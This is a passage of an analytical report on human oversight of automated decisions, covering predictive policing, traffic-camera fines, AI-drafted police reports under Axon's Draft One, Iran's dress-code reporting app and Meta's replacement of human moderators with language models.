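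Officials call attempted strangulation the main sign of lethal danger in cases of physical violence, but they are only now adding it to the form. Until they do, the officer's power to raise the risk level is the safeguard for anything the existing questions miss. The ministry could test this safeguard without a new experiment by counting how often officers raised the level when a woman said that her partner had tried to strangle her.

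### Chicago's list of people at risk of shootings

VioGén starts from a report of violence and leads to protection for the victim. In the early 2010s, Chicago police introduced the Strategic Subject List, which started from arrest records and could include people who were not suspected of a current crime. It estimated how likely someone was to be involved in a shooting, as victim or attacker. Early versions used information on whether people had been arrested alongside someone who was later killed. Later versions gave scores of up to 500, based on factors such as age, arrests and having been shot before.

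Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood of the RAND Corporation evaluated the 2013 pilot in *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016). The 426 people on the pilot list were no less likely than similar people not on it to become victims of a shooting, but they were more likely to be arrested for one. The researchers suspected that some officers had used the list to find suspects for unsolved shootings. Commanders had received little guidance on what to do with the names.

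One official use was a home visit, in which police warned people about the consequences of violence and offered help. The Verge's *Heat Listed* (2021) reports that Robert McDaniel had no record of violence when police came to his door in 2013. He says the attention made neighbours think he was an informant, and that he was later shot twice because of this. If he is right, the forecast helped cause the violence it predicted.

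The police replied that RAND had studied an early version of the model and that it had since improved, but they stopped using the scores in November 2019. In a review two months later, the city's inspector general identified three problems: unreliable scores, poorly trained officers and the weight given to arrests that had never led to a conviction. An officer could have ignored any single score, but the score did not show whether the arrests behind it had led to convictions.

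### Predictive policing in Britain

Amnesty International UK found in *Automated Racism* (2025) that at least 33 British police forces had used predictive tools. Thirty-two had used them to forecast where crime would happen, and 11 to assess individuals. Amnesty argues that the tools learn from records of stops and arrests, which reflect where police already go and whom they already suspect. More patrols in a black neighbourhood produce more records, which then seem to justify more patrols. Amnesty wants the government to ban both kinds of tool.

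The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that forces use data to make the most of limited resources, and that the public would expect them to focus on the areas with the most reported crime. It called hotspot patrols an effective deterrent, but acknowledged that stop and search can do harm, particularly to black people. This is a reasonable defence of sending officers to a busy street on a Saturday night, but it applies much less to the 11 forces that assessed individuals.

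Bristol shows how weak the oversight of individual scores can be. The city council and Avon and Somerset Police built models that scored adults and children, using data that included mental health records and free school meals. Cardoso (2026) writes in *Police use of AI*, for Liberty, that the underlying database held data on over 90% of the city's population. Two models ran for years before they were withdrawn as inaccurate and unfit for use. The force said that an ethics group reviewed its AI systems. A records request in 2023 showed that the group had never met, because no model had raised a potential ethical issue, although the group was presumably meant to find such issues. The government has since created a body called Police.AI to scrutinise these systems, and Cardoso wants it to have the power to regulate them.

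### Where the EU draws the line

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their behaviour or reliability. The ban doesn't apply to software that supports a human assessment of a person's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Because the ban concerns predictions about people, most hotspot maps would fall outside it even if Britain were still in the EU.

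VioGén forecasts whether a particular man will attack again, so it predicts a crime even though the police describe the result as the woman's risk. The forecast is probably still lawful because it doesn't rely solely on the kind of personal characteristics the ban covers. Some items on the form, including jealousy and mental illness, are closer to those characteristics, but a case begins with a reported or suspected offence, and many answers concern things the police can verify, such as an injury.

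The exception doesn't closely fit VioGén, because the software estimates the chance of a future assault rather than helping to establish whether the man committed the one the woman reported. Its legality therefore depends mainly on how the word "solely" in the ban is interpreted. The Act applies only if a fixed sum of points counts as AI, which is open to question. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* assumes that it does and places VioGén in the high-risk category, which is subject to strict duties but not banned.

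The Chicago list would have been much harder to defend. Its makers could have argued that arrests are verifiable facts, but an old arrest doesn't link anyone to a new shooting, and the Act's preamble says that people should not be judged on predicted behaviour without a reasonable suspicion based on facts. They could have added that the score also predicted victims. That argument is stronger in theory, since one score covered both risks, but it would be hard to maintain once officers treated the people on the list as suspects.

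An officer's review of the score would not necessarily have met the exception, which also depends on whether the evidence came before the score. A detective who already has evidence against someone and then consults the software might satisfy it, but one who takes a name from the list and then looks for evidence, as RAND suspected some in Chicago had done, would not.

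## Cameras that lead to fines and other penalties

Roadside cameras in Queensland and the Netherlands photograph passing drivers, and software picks out those who seem to be holding a phone. A reviewer can check each selection against the photograph, which isn't possible with a forecast of violence. Reviewers also don't have to hurry, as they would if officers were being sent to a scene. But the software alone clears nearly all drivers, so these cameras are closer to substitutive automation than most police systems are.

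### From the photograph to the fine

The Dutch police call their camera MONOcam. An officer sets it up on a bridge over the road and connects it to a laptop in a van. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the software finds and reads each number plate, locates the windscreen and searches the driver's side for hands, electronic devices and phone holders. If it detects a hand with a device that isn't in a holder, it saves the photographs as a possible offence.

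Isabelle Donatz-Fest of Utrecht University spent more than 120 hours with Dutch traffic police to see how they handle the photographs the camera system saves. *Values? Camera? Action!* (2024) describes how the officer in the van decides whether each photograph shows an offence and checks that the software has read the plate correctly. A second officer reviews the confirmed cases. If both agree, a report goes to the government's collection agency, which handles the fine, and the driver can appeal.

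Queensland's transport department introduced cameras to detect phone use and unfastened seatbelts in July 2021, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*. Staff at Acusensus, the private company that makes the cameras, do the first human check. They review every picture that the software flags, after automatic cropping has hidden irrelevant details. Two people at the Queensland Revenue Office then decide whether to issue a fine, which the recipient can contest in court.

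### What the reviewers in Queensland see

The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives rounded figures for each stage in 2024:

| Stage | Cases | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment by the software | 208.4 million | – |
| Review by the vendor's staff | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Review by the revenue office | 137,000 | 5.1% |
| Fine issued | 114,000 | 83% |

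So a person looked at about one assessment in 77. The share of photographs that people saw may be somewhat higher, because the software can assess the same photograph for both offences. If it assessed every photograph for both and rarely flagged the same one twice, people saw about 2.6% of the photographs.

In Queensland, the vendor's staff rejected about 95% of the cases they reviewed, so they clearly don't approve whatever the software sends them. If they and the revenue office had approved every case, the state would have issued 2.7 million fines instead of 114,000. Officers in Spain reportedly change only 5% of VioGén's risk scores, and it is hard to tell whether they agree with the rest or simply accept them.

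Reviewers see only the photographs the software sends them, so they can catch its false positives but not its false negatives. If the software had missed an offence in one in 2,000 of the 205.7 million assessments it cleared, it would have missed about 103,000 offences, nearly as many as the fines, and the figures in the table would be the same. To estimate how many offences the software misses, the department would have to have people check a random sample of cleared photographs. At that rate, they would expect to find about ten offences in a sample of 20,000.

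The transport department audits the system every week to check that the software's results agree with human assessments. Such audits can reveal missed offences only if they include photographs that the software has cleared. In the Netherlands, MONOcam deletes those photographs immediately, so no one can check them later. This protects the privacy of drivers who have done nothing wrong, which is probably worth the loss of information. The officer's laptop briefly shows every passing car, so the police could still measure misses by having someone watch the pictures as they come in.

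Missed offences may be unevenly distributed, although they don't harm anyone in the way a wrongful fine does. Donatz-Fest noticed that coated windscreens, common on expensive cars, often turned blue or purple in the photographs. When the picture wasn't clear enough, officers had to let go some drivers who were probably on their phones. Rain also caused problems, and the software sometimes mistook windscreen wipers for phones.

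The Queensland Audit Office's figures count only how many cases reached each stage, although the office presents them as evidence of the programme's accuracy. The total for fines includes an unstated number that were later withdrawn, so readers can't calculate even a minimum rate of wrongful fines.

The auditor found that oversight of the programme included clear responsibilities, regular meetings and several useful safeguards, such as the human reviews. But the department had not done a full ethical risk assessment, a year after a state policy began to require one, so it did not know whether it had identified all the risks. In its reply, which the Queensland Audit Office published, the department pointed out that the cameras were older than the policy. The auditor accepted this as a reason for the earlier omission but still wanted the assessment done, and the department agreed to do it.

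### A hand without a phone

In October 2023, Tim Hanssen scratched his head while driving on the A2 motorway near Weert, in the south of the Netherlands. The following month he received a fine of €380, plus €9 in administrative costs, for holding a phone (AI Incident Database, *Incident 860*). The fine for this offence has since risen to €440, among the highest in Europe, according to NL Times' *Dutch traffic fines among Europe's highest* (2026).

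Hanssen, who works with AI, looked up the photograph. The Jerusalem Post's *AI falsely accuses, fines artificial intelligence expert of using phone while driving* (2024) reports that it clearly showed him scratching his head with his free hand, and points out that a police officer must have approved the fine. Under the procedure Donatz-Fest describes, two officers would have approved it. Hanssen appealed, which could take up to 26 weeks. He was still waiting when the case made the news in February 2024, and there seems to be no public record of the outcome.

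Hanssen suspects that the software treats a hand near the head as a sign of a phone call. In his own experiment, an AI model recognised a pen in someone's hand but labelled it a toothbrush when it was close to the mouth. If he is right, the officers may have made the same mistake for the same reason. During Donatz-Fest's fieldwork, an experienced officer wanted to confirm a case in which the phone was hard to see, because the driver's posture and gaze were enough for him. A less experienced colleague objected, and they deleted the photograph. A reviewer who relies on posture adds little protection if the software has already picked out drivers on the same basis.

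Officers often told Donatz-Fest "when in doubt, throw it out", but they differed over what counted as doubt. Some were very strict, while others approved pictures in which the supposed phone could have been a pen. Only one officer in each team had received formal training, and the rest learned from that colleague.

The officers were also less careful with number plates, which the software usually reads correctly. One noticed a misread digit in a photograph he was about to reject anyway, then admitted that he probably hadn't checked any of the other plates. "That really makes you lazy," he said. A misread plate could send the fine to someone who was never on that road.

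Mulach's *How did AI and humans get this mobile phone fine so wrong?* describes a similar case in Queensland. A Brisbane driver called Anthony was fined A$1,161 for having a phone on his lap, when it was in a holder on the windscreen. The authorities withdrew the fine after the journalist investigated. The official reviewers had looked at the pictures and missed the mistake, though it was obvious to someone else who looked at them.

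### Why traffic fines suit automation

Dutch police had long found the ban on using a phone while driving hard to enforce, because officers had to stop drivers one at a time. With MONOcam, one officer can check every driver who passes under a bridge. NL Times reports that the number of drivers fined for using a phone rose 35% in 2022, to 115,575. The police attribute this mainly to the cameras, although lockdowns had also reduced traffic the year before. These figures don't show whether the roads became safer.

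There are good reasons to accept more automation in camera enforcement than in an arrest. The rule is narrow, and a clear photograph usually shows whether someone has broken it. The camera photographs every driver, so no officer chooses whom to stop. The authorities can refund a mistaken fine, but they could not undo the 30 hours Robert Williams spent in a Detroit cell. Anyone who disagrees with a fine can appeal.

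But even a simple rule may depend on something the camera can't record. At the Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025) on the audit, the committee's chair, James Lister, described constituents who couldn't wear a seatbelt for medical reasons. For years, they had shown police officers a doctor's letter from the glove box. The photograph showed only an unfastened belt, so a closer look at it would not have helped them. They learned from the fine that the letter was no longer enough and that they needed a new form.

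The penalty isn't trivial for everyone, and appealing takes effort. The Dutch police had planned an online portal where drivers could see their photographs, but it still didn't exist when Donatz-Fest finished the fieldwork in 2022. One officer arranged for a driver to see the picture at a local police station, and the driver then accepted the fine. Another told people to file a formal objection, which could take up to a year. He worried that some stopped paying while they waited, so their fines grew and they fell into debt. Others may pay a wrongful fine to be rid of it, in which case successful appeals will undercount the mistakes.

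Sending the photograph with every fine would solve much of this. Hanssen could see what had gone wrong just by looking at his, and guilty drivers would have less reason to appeal. Sending photographs would not justify removing the reviewers, and removing them could also conflict with the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions.

### Iran's dress code

Police can also use a camera that sees into every car to help enforce other rules. Donatz-Fest saw a Dutch officer look up the number plate of a man who had made a rude gesture at MONOcam. The car was uninsured, so the officer fined the owner and used the photograph as evidence. Another time, a colleague investigating a firearm incident phoned to ask for a picture of a driver.

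Iran uses surveillance to enforce a law that requires women to cover their hair. The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran reported in March 2025 that officials used drones to watch women in public places, and that a university in Tehran installed facial recognition at its entrance gate to find students without a head covering (quoted in AccessWDUN, 2025). The investigators also believed that officials used cameras on major roads to look for women with uncovered hair.

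Police officers and members of the public vetted by the authorities can also use a police phone app called Nazer to report an uncovered woman in a vehicle. They enter the number plate, place and time, and the app flags the vehicle to the police. According to Iran International, the owner then automatically receives a message about the alleged violation, warning that the vehicle will be impounded if it happens again. In September 2024 the authorities extended the app to ambulances, taxis and public transport. Al-Monitor (2025) reports the mission's finding that the authorities were still confiscating women's vehicles.

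In Queensland, people decide whether to act on the suspected offences that software flags. With Nazer, someone reports a woman for not covering her hair and software sends a warning, apparently before any official has checked the report. The warning goes to the vehicle's owner, who may be the woman's father or a taxi driver. An owner who fears losing the car has a strong reason to make her cover her hair, so the system puts pressure on her even when no police officer is nearby.

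The mission objects that the state uses this technology to suppress dissent and restrict women's freedom. Human review, the usual remedy, would not answer that objection, which applies even when the identification is correct. A trained officer who checked each report before the message went out would spare women who had in fact covered their hair and owners whose number plates someone had mistyped, but the others would receive the same threats as before.

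Greater accuracy could even make matters worse. A false negative on a Dutch motorway lets a dangerous driver go unpunished, but in Iran it spares a woman punishment for going out dressed as she chooses. A reviewer there who carefully approved only correct reports would help the state find more such women, while one who quietly rejected those reports would protect them.

Banning the app would leave the dress code in place, and police could enforce it without software, so a defender of the technology might blame the law instead. But officers can stop only so many women, and some may prefer to ignore violations. The app removes much of that practical limit by letting civilians report any passing car and warning its owner without taking up an officer's time.

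## Police reports drafted by AI

An officer checking a draft police report was usually at the scene and can compare the software's account with his or her own memory, whereas a reviewer looking at a traffic photograph knows only what the picture shows. That should make checking a report one of the easier human checks to do well, though reading the draft may change what the officer remembers.

Most of the research concerns Draft One, software that the American company Axon introduced in April 2024. Axon is the world's largest maker of police body cameras, so many forces already had the recordings that the software needs. In *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, most of them Axon employees, report that 326 police agencies were piloting Draft One.

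### From the recording to the report

The officer selects the recordings to use, then fills in a form described in Axon's *Draft One User Guide*, entering the type of incident, the severity of the charge, whether there was an arrest, and a length for the draft, starting at around 200 words. Speech recognition software transcribes the audio, and a version of ChatGPT turns the transcript into a narrative. According to Kulkarni and colleagues, the details on the form don't influence the text, so that the draft contains no conclusions about the suspect.

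Where the transcript lacks something, such as what a suspect looked like, the draft contains a blank marked "INSERT". The officer has to edit or delete every blank before continuing, and then signs with his or her full name. In the standard declaration, which a force can reword or turn off, the officer confirms that he or she has reviewed the report, believes it matches his or her recollection and is willing to testify to its accuracy. The officer then copies the text into the force's records system.

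Draft One uses only the sound from a recording, not the video. A deputy police chief in Anchorage, Alaska, quoted by the EFF, pointed out that the software can't report what officers saw but didn't mention. Forces can fill some of these gaps by training officers to describe aloud what they see and do, but the description is still only the officer's version. Readers who know that the report came from a recording may give it too much weight.

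A police report matters because it is often the only official account of an incident. In *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, Ferguson (2025) traces the report's influence through charging, detention before trial, plea bargaining and sentencing. He is most concerned about minor offences, where police investigate little further. Most American cases never go to trial, so a suspect may accept a plea deal without anyone questioning the officer under oath. If a case does go to trial, the officer may reread the report months later to prepare to testify.

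### What a draft can do to memory

In The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025), the head of Utah's association of criminal defence lawyers warns that officers could end up testifying to what the software picked up instead of what they observed. He fears they will absorb the software's account, much as people who compare notes tend to absorb each other's observations. Lawyers would have trouble exposing this in cross-examination, because the officer would be sincere.

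In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained errors, and then took memory tests. The errors made their memories significantly worse, and people who identified strongly with the police were especially susceptible. Actively looking for errors in the report and watching body-camera footage each largely protected against this effect.

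These participants had only read about the incident, and an officer who was there may remember it better. But an officer with ten reports to write may confuse one call with another, and probably checks for errors less carefully than a volunteer in an experiment.

Writing their own account first seems to help officers keep other people's errors out of their reports. *Writing Alone or Together*, a paper on police officers' joint reports, describes an experiment in which officers wrote individual accounts before discussing the incident with colleagues. After the discussion, 59% changed their reports, but none added the errors they had heard. An officer could likewise write a few lines from memory before opening the AI draft, or record a spoken summary at the scene. Writing the lines would take some of the time the software is meant to save.

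### Blanks, planted errors and a frog

Axon responds to the worry about careless checking by saying that an officer can't submit a draft without working through it. Kulkarni and colleagues present the compulsory blanks and the signature as protection against automation bias. The blanks make officers look at certain parts of the text, but they don't direct officers to false sentences elsewhere. The EFF also found that Axon had told one police department about a bug that let officers get around the safeguards at least three times.

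Forces can turn on a stricter setting that inserts obvious errors, which the officer must find and remove. Police in Frederick and Wheat Ridge, Colorado, use it, while those in Arvada and Westminster have disabled it, according to Westword. Axon's chief executive has said that most agencies leave it off, according to Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog*.

Six deputies at the sheriff's office in Summit County, Utah, tried Draft One for 90 days with a setting turned on that plants errors in its drafts. The office considered the setting essential to adopting the software, but finding the errors took time, the savings were unimpressive, and the office decided not to pay for Draft One. Police in nearby Heber City were testing the software with the setting off, and their chief, Parker Sever, hadn't known the setting existed.

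Heber City is better known for a draft that said an officer had turned into a frog. In FOX 13's *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, a sergeant there explains that the software had picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background. He says the incident taught the department the importance of correcting drafts. The Park Record reports that Sever told the city council in late October 2025, before his department's trial, about a frog in a report from West Jordan, where his son-in-law is a police officer. In that version, the film was *Harry Potter*. These may be two separate incidents, or one story retold about different towns. The reports also don't establish which company's software was responsible.

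Anyone who reads the draft will notice a frog or an absurd planted sentence, so removing it shows only that the officer read the text, not that he or she compared it with what happened. Plausible errors are more dangerous. The EFF gives the example of a suspect who says "yeah" to show that he is listening, which the software might report as agreement or even a confession. Axon could also plant plausible errors, such as a wrong street or a remark attributed to the wrong person, but the software would have to reveal any that the officer missed before he or she signed. Otherwise, the officer would be signing a report that Axon had deliberately made less accurate.

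### Whether it saves time

Police forces buy the software to save time, which it does only if checking a draft is faster than writing one. Axon cites an estimate that officers spend up to 40% of their time writing reports, but the estimate comes from a survey published in 1992. The incentive is just as strong in Britain, where the Home Office plans to automate case files as part of a wider expansion of AI in policing. In *LLM Evaluation*, Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) list witness statements and summaries for charging decisions among the possible uses of language models.

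Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, ran the first randomised trial of Draft One with police in Manchester, New Hampshire. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use it and 43 to write reports as usual. They timed 755 reports, from when an officer opened each one in the records system until the officer submitted it, and found no significant time saving.

The main estimate was a saving of about 30 minutes per report, with a standard error of 40 minutes. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 107 minutes saved to 48 minutes lost, so this result alone can't rule out a useful saving. A few reports stayed open for a very long time, presumably while officers did other things, and the durations varied about eleven times as much as the researchers had assumed when planning the trial.

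A further, unplanned analysis that excluded the longest 5% of reports is more informative. In it, officers using the software took about 3 minutes longer, with an interval from 4 minutes saved to 10 minutes lost. That is hard to reconcile with the average saving of 22 minutes that users reported to Axon, let alone the 82% saving an officer claimed in an Axon press release. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year also showed no significant saving.

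Adams and colleagues suggest that many officers already used templates, and that much of the work is entering data about people and property, which Draft One doesn't do. They studied one department and a version of Draft One built on GPT-4. A newer model may write drafts that need fewer corrections, but it won't shorten the data entry unless it does that too.

Users are more enthusiastic. Sever told KPCW (*Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing*, 2026) that a report that once took an hour now takes about ten minutes. In a survey after the Manchester trial, Boehme, Adams and colleagues (*Writing at the speed of hype*, 2025) found that 48% of the officers who had used Draft One reported saving time. Some of them may have saved time on the narrative, the part Draft One helped with, but the trial gives little reason to think that the whole report took less time.

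A British pilot of a different tool, then in its first version, had worse results. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) examines software that Hertfordshire police used to turn interviews with domestic abuse victims into witness statements. Adams, quoted by the ACLU, says the software added 18.5 minutes per incident. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that the statements were also less readable than those officers wrote, and that some contained invented details. VinciWorks' *Police told to hit pause on AI-generated court statements* reports that Police.AI, the new national body, has since told some forces to stop using AI-generated court statements until they have properly assessed the software.

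### What supervisors notice

Sever expects supervisors, who must approve each report, to catch whatever officers miss. In a later experiment, Adams and other researchers asked 92 supervisors, who had approved reports for almost 22 years on average, to assess 80 reports from a randomised trial. Officers had used Draft One for 20 of them. The supervisors didn't know which, and their guesses were no better than chance.

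Supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. Overall quality did not differ reliably. The evidence on accuracy is moderate. The p-value was 0.038, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about once in 26 such comparisons if there were no real effect, and the researchers compared six aspects of quality, which made a chance finding more likely. All six estimates were negative, but this is weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because the same supervisor rated a report on every aspect.

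Axon's own study seems more favourable. Kulkarni and colleagues had 24 experts compare 113 pairs of reports without knowing which were AI-assisted. They rated the AI-assisted reports higher on terminology (4.20 against 3.97 out of 5) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75), and about the same on completeness, neutrality and objectivity. The experts did not rate accuracy, so the two studies are compatible, and the results do not rule out critics' fear that AI-assisted reports read better without being more accurate.

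The ACLU concludes that the software's authoritative style doesn't fool experienced police managers. The managers gave AI-assisted reports lower marks for accuracy and completeness than the other reports, but they approved about 22% of each group. Supervisors can send back a muddled report, but they weren't at the scene and can't fill in what the officer saw unless they watch the footage.

### The drafts that nobody kept

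In July 2025 the EFF published an investigation of Draft One that drew on police records and Axon's manuals. It found that the software didn't store its drafts. Once an officer had copied the text and closed the window, only the edited version remained. The logs showed that an officer had requested a draft and signed the declaration, but not what the officer had changed. An Axon product manager said the company had deliberately chosen not to store drafts because it didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

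Another Axon manager compared the draft to the unfinished versions of a report that an officer types in a word processor, which nobody expects the police to keep. The comparison is weak, because the officer wrote all of those versions. A better defence of discarding the draft is that the recording usually survives, so a lawyer can check the report against it. That check can reveal a misquoted remark, but not whether the software or the officer made the error. Without the draft, an officer accused of lying could blame the software, and an honest officer could not prove that the software was at fault.

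Even finding AI-drafted reports could be difficult. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told the EFF that they couldn't list those written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it required each report to disclose the use of Draft One and could search for the product's name.

The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuses to accept any police narrative produced with the help of AI. In a memo, the office cites "legitimate concerns about some of the products on the market now" but hopes that such reports will become reliable in the near future. Refusing them means prosecutors don't have to separate the officer's words from the software's, as long as officers admit to using it. Without a disclosure or a stored draft, prosecutors would have difficulty telling whether AI was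 used, since experienced supervisors couldn't.

### What California now requires

Utah was the first state to require police to disclose AI-written reports, and California followed in October 2025 with a law known as SB 524, according to Kiowa County Press. The rules are now in section 13663 of the California Penal Code:

- The report must name every AI program used and state prominently that AI wrote all or part of it.
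- The officer must sign to confirm having reviewed the report and that its facts are true.
- The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report.
- It must also keep a record of who used the software and which footage went into it.

Draft One, as the EFF described it three months before the law passed, could not have met the third requirement.

A court can now learn whether the officer or Draft One first wrote a sentence in a report, which the recording alone wouldn't reveal. Suppose a report says that a suspect made a threatening gesture. If that sentence is missing from the first draft, the officer added it and can explain what the gesture was. If it is in the first draft, Draft One wrote it without seeing the suspect, so it must have come from something said on the recording or from the software's guess. A defence lawyer can then ask whether the officer saw the gesture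 or only left the sentence in.

The law has gaps. It defines the first draft as the initial text that the AI produces, so an officer who generates a second version need not keep the second version. It also doesn't say when prosecutors must give a draft to the defence, so the ordinary disclosure rules apply. And a draft doesn't count as the officer's statement, which seems fair since the officer didn't write it, but this means a lawyer can't simply present an error in the draft as the officer's own earlier account.

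When an officer leaves a sentence in the draft unchanged, the officer may have remembered the event that way or may not have read the sentence carefully. A VioGén score that an officer leaves alone is ambiguous in the same way. If a police force keeps the drafts, it can compare a random sample with the footage and count how many of the software's mistakes officers corrected. Storing the drafts takes none of an officer's time, whereas Summit County found planted errors too slow.

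## Meta's replacement of human moderators by language models

Meta is handing much of its content moderation to large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. Human moderators decide whether posts on Facebook and Instagram break the rules. When a language model replaces a moderator, its decision takes effect without anyone approving it, whereas a police officer who uses Draft One still has to sign the report. Meta's automation is therefore substitutive, and it now extends to posts that older software could not classify with confidence.

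### From an upload to a penalty

Platforms automated most of their moderation long before language models were good enough to help. The simplest method is matching. Once moderators confirm that a video is terrorist propaganda, for example, the platform stores a digital fingerprint of it, called a hash. Software compares new uploads with the stored hashes and can block a copy before anyone sees it. Matching finds only material that somebody has already identified, and it can't tell a propagandist sharing the video from a journalist showing it in a news report.

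For new material, platforms use classifiers, which are programs trained on large numbers of past decisions. A classifier scores each post for how likely it is to break a particular rule. The platform then sets thresholds, as with face recognition. It might automatically remove posts that score above 0.95, leave up those below 0.60 and send the rest to human moderators.

The uncertain posts go into a review queue, along with many that users have reported. Platforms usually put the most dangerous or widely viewed posts first. A moderator decides which rule a post breaks, if any, often within seconds. If it breaks one, the platform may remove the post, record a strike against the user's account, limit what the user can do and eventually disable the account.

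Human reviewers correct the classifier as they work through the queue of content it has flagged. YouTube says in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) that every quarter its reviewers judge millions of videos flagged by its software to be within its rules. The reviewers' decisions then help to train the next version of the software.

### What a language model does differently

A classifier learns a rule from examples, so when the company changes the rule, engineers have to collect new examples and retrain the classifier. A language model can take the written policy as input along with the post and assess whether the post breaks it, so editing the text may be enough to change the policy. Language models should also handle satire and new slang better than older classifiers, which find them confusing, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is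 too fast*.

A language model can apply a written policy to a post, as a human moderator does, so it can decide the cases in the review queue as well as sort them. It can also produce a reason for each decision, which helps auditors, although the reason can be plausible even when the decision is wrong.

According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which relays reporting by the Financial Times, Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, so they don't rely on the written policy alone. If those reviewers consistently misunderstood a dialect, the models may have picked up the same misunderstanding. Meta reportedly used Google's Gemini at first and then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Such a switch immediately changes how the company judges every post in the queue.

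Meta began more cautiously. In May 2025, it said that language models were outperforming people in some policy areas, and that it was using them to take posts out of the review queue when it was "highly confident" the posts broke no rules. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025) quotes the company as saying that this let reviewers concentrate on posts more likely to be violations. A mistake at this stage leaves a harmful post online, where no reviewer will see it unless someone reports it, but it does not punish an innocent user.

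### YouTube's experience in 2020

YouTube had already tried moderating with far fewer people when the pandemic sent its reviewers home in March 2020. It let its software remove more videos without human review, accepting more mistakes, instead of removing only what the remaining staff had time to check. The counts below come mostly from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and the percentages in the third and last rows are calculated from them.

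| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| Appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | about 40,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy when removing videos for violent extremism and child safety. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, and some of the extra removals were surely correct. The software was also fast. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that 42% of all videos removed that quarter had no views.

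The true error rate is unknown. YouTube reversed 1.4% of removals, so at least that share were mistakes. Removals that nobody appealed were very probably wrong less often than those that were appealed, because people who upload spam have little reason to appeal. If both had been wrong equally often, the overall error rate would have been about 50%. The proportion of users who appealed hardly changed, even though an appeal had become twice as likely to succeed, so the appeal rate alone would not have revealed the loss of accuracy. The EFF found that Instagram recorded no appeals that quarter, so there was no appeal rate to examine there.

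YouTube also did not issue strikes for videos that software had removed without human review, unless it was very confident that they broke the rules. Most mistaken removals therefore did not put the uploader's account at risk.

By September, YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020) reports that YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said machines couldn't be as precise as people. He also said the company relied on trained reviewers for harder decisions about hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. The return was only partial, as software still made most removals.

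YouTube's error rates from 2020 are a poor guide to Meta's, because the classifiers of that time were much weaker than today's language models. YouTube also made its software more aggressive when it lost its reviewers, and the figures don't distinguish the effects of the two changes. But a company that expects its software to make more mistakes can still copy YouTube's rule on strikes.

### Meta's plan and its pace

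Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI across its apps "over the next few years" and rely less on outside companies for moderation. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that have supplied moderators. Meta said it would still employ people to review content, but it wants software to take over repetitive reviews of graphic material and the pursuit of scammers and drug dealers who keep changing their tactics.

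According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people continue to write the policies, train and test the models, and make the decisions with the most serious consequences. The company's two examples of such decisions are final rulings on appeals against the loss of an account and legally required reports to law enforcement. Meta does not promise that a person will review a case before an account is removed, and it does not say who will decide appeals about individual posts.

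By June, according to heise online, language models were handling half of the requests that used to go to human reviewers. Meta planned to raise the share to more than 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Both figures cover only the review queue, and most moderation was already automatic. The change is still faster than "the next few years" suggests. Some insiders told the Financial Times that it was too fast and that Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance, which Meta denies.

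According to the same report, the change will save Meta billions of dollars and help pay for its investment in AI. Meta denies that this is the reason and says it wants better moderation. It could have both motives, and wanting to save money wouldn't make the models less accurate. But it does make the test results more important, because a company that stands to save billions may be tempted to accept weak evidence.

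### What the test results leave out

Meta's main evidence is that its systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more actual violations. It gave these figures in June and again in November, when a statement quoted in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) attributed them to "the latest tests". Either the results had not changed in five months or Meta was repeating the old ones. It is also unclear whether the figures apply to Gemini, Muse Spark or both.

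Meta has not published how many posts were in the tests, how it chose them, which languages they were in or what it counted as a mistake. The full statement refers to mistakes "when enforcing against violating content", which probably means wrongful removals but could also include applying the wrong rule or too harsh a penalty.

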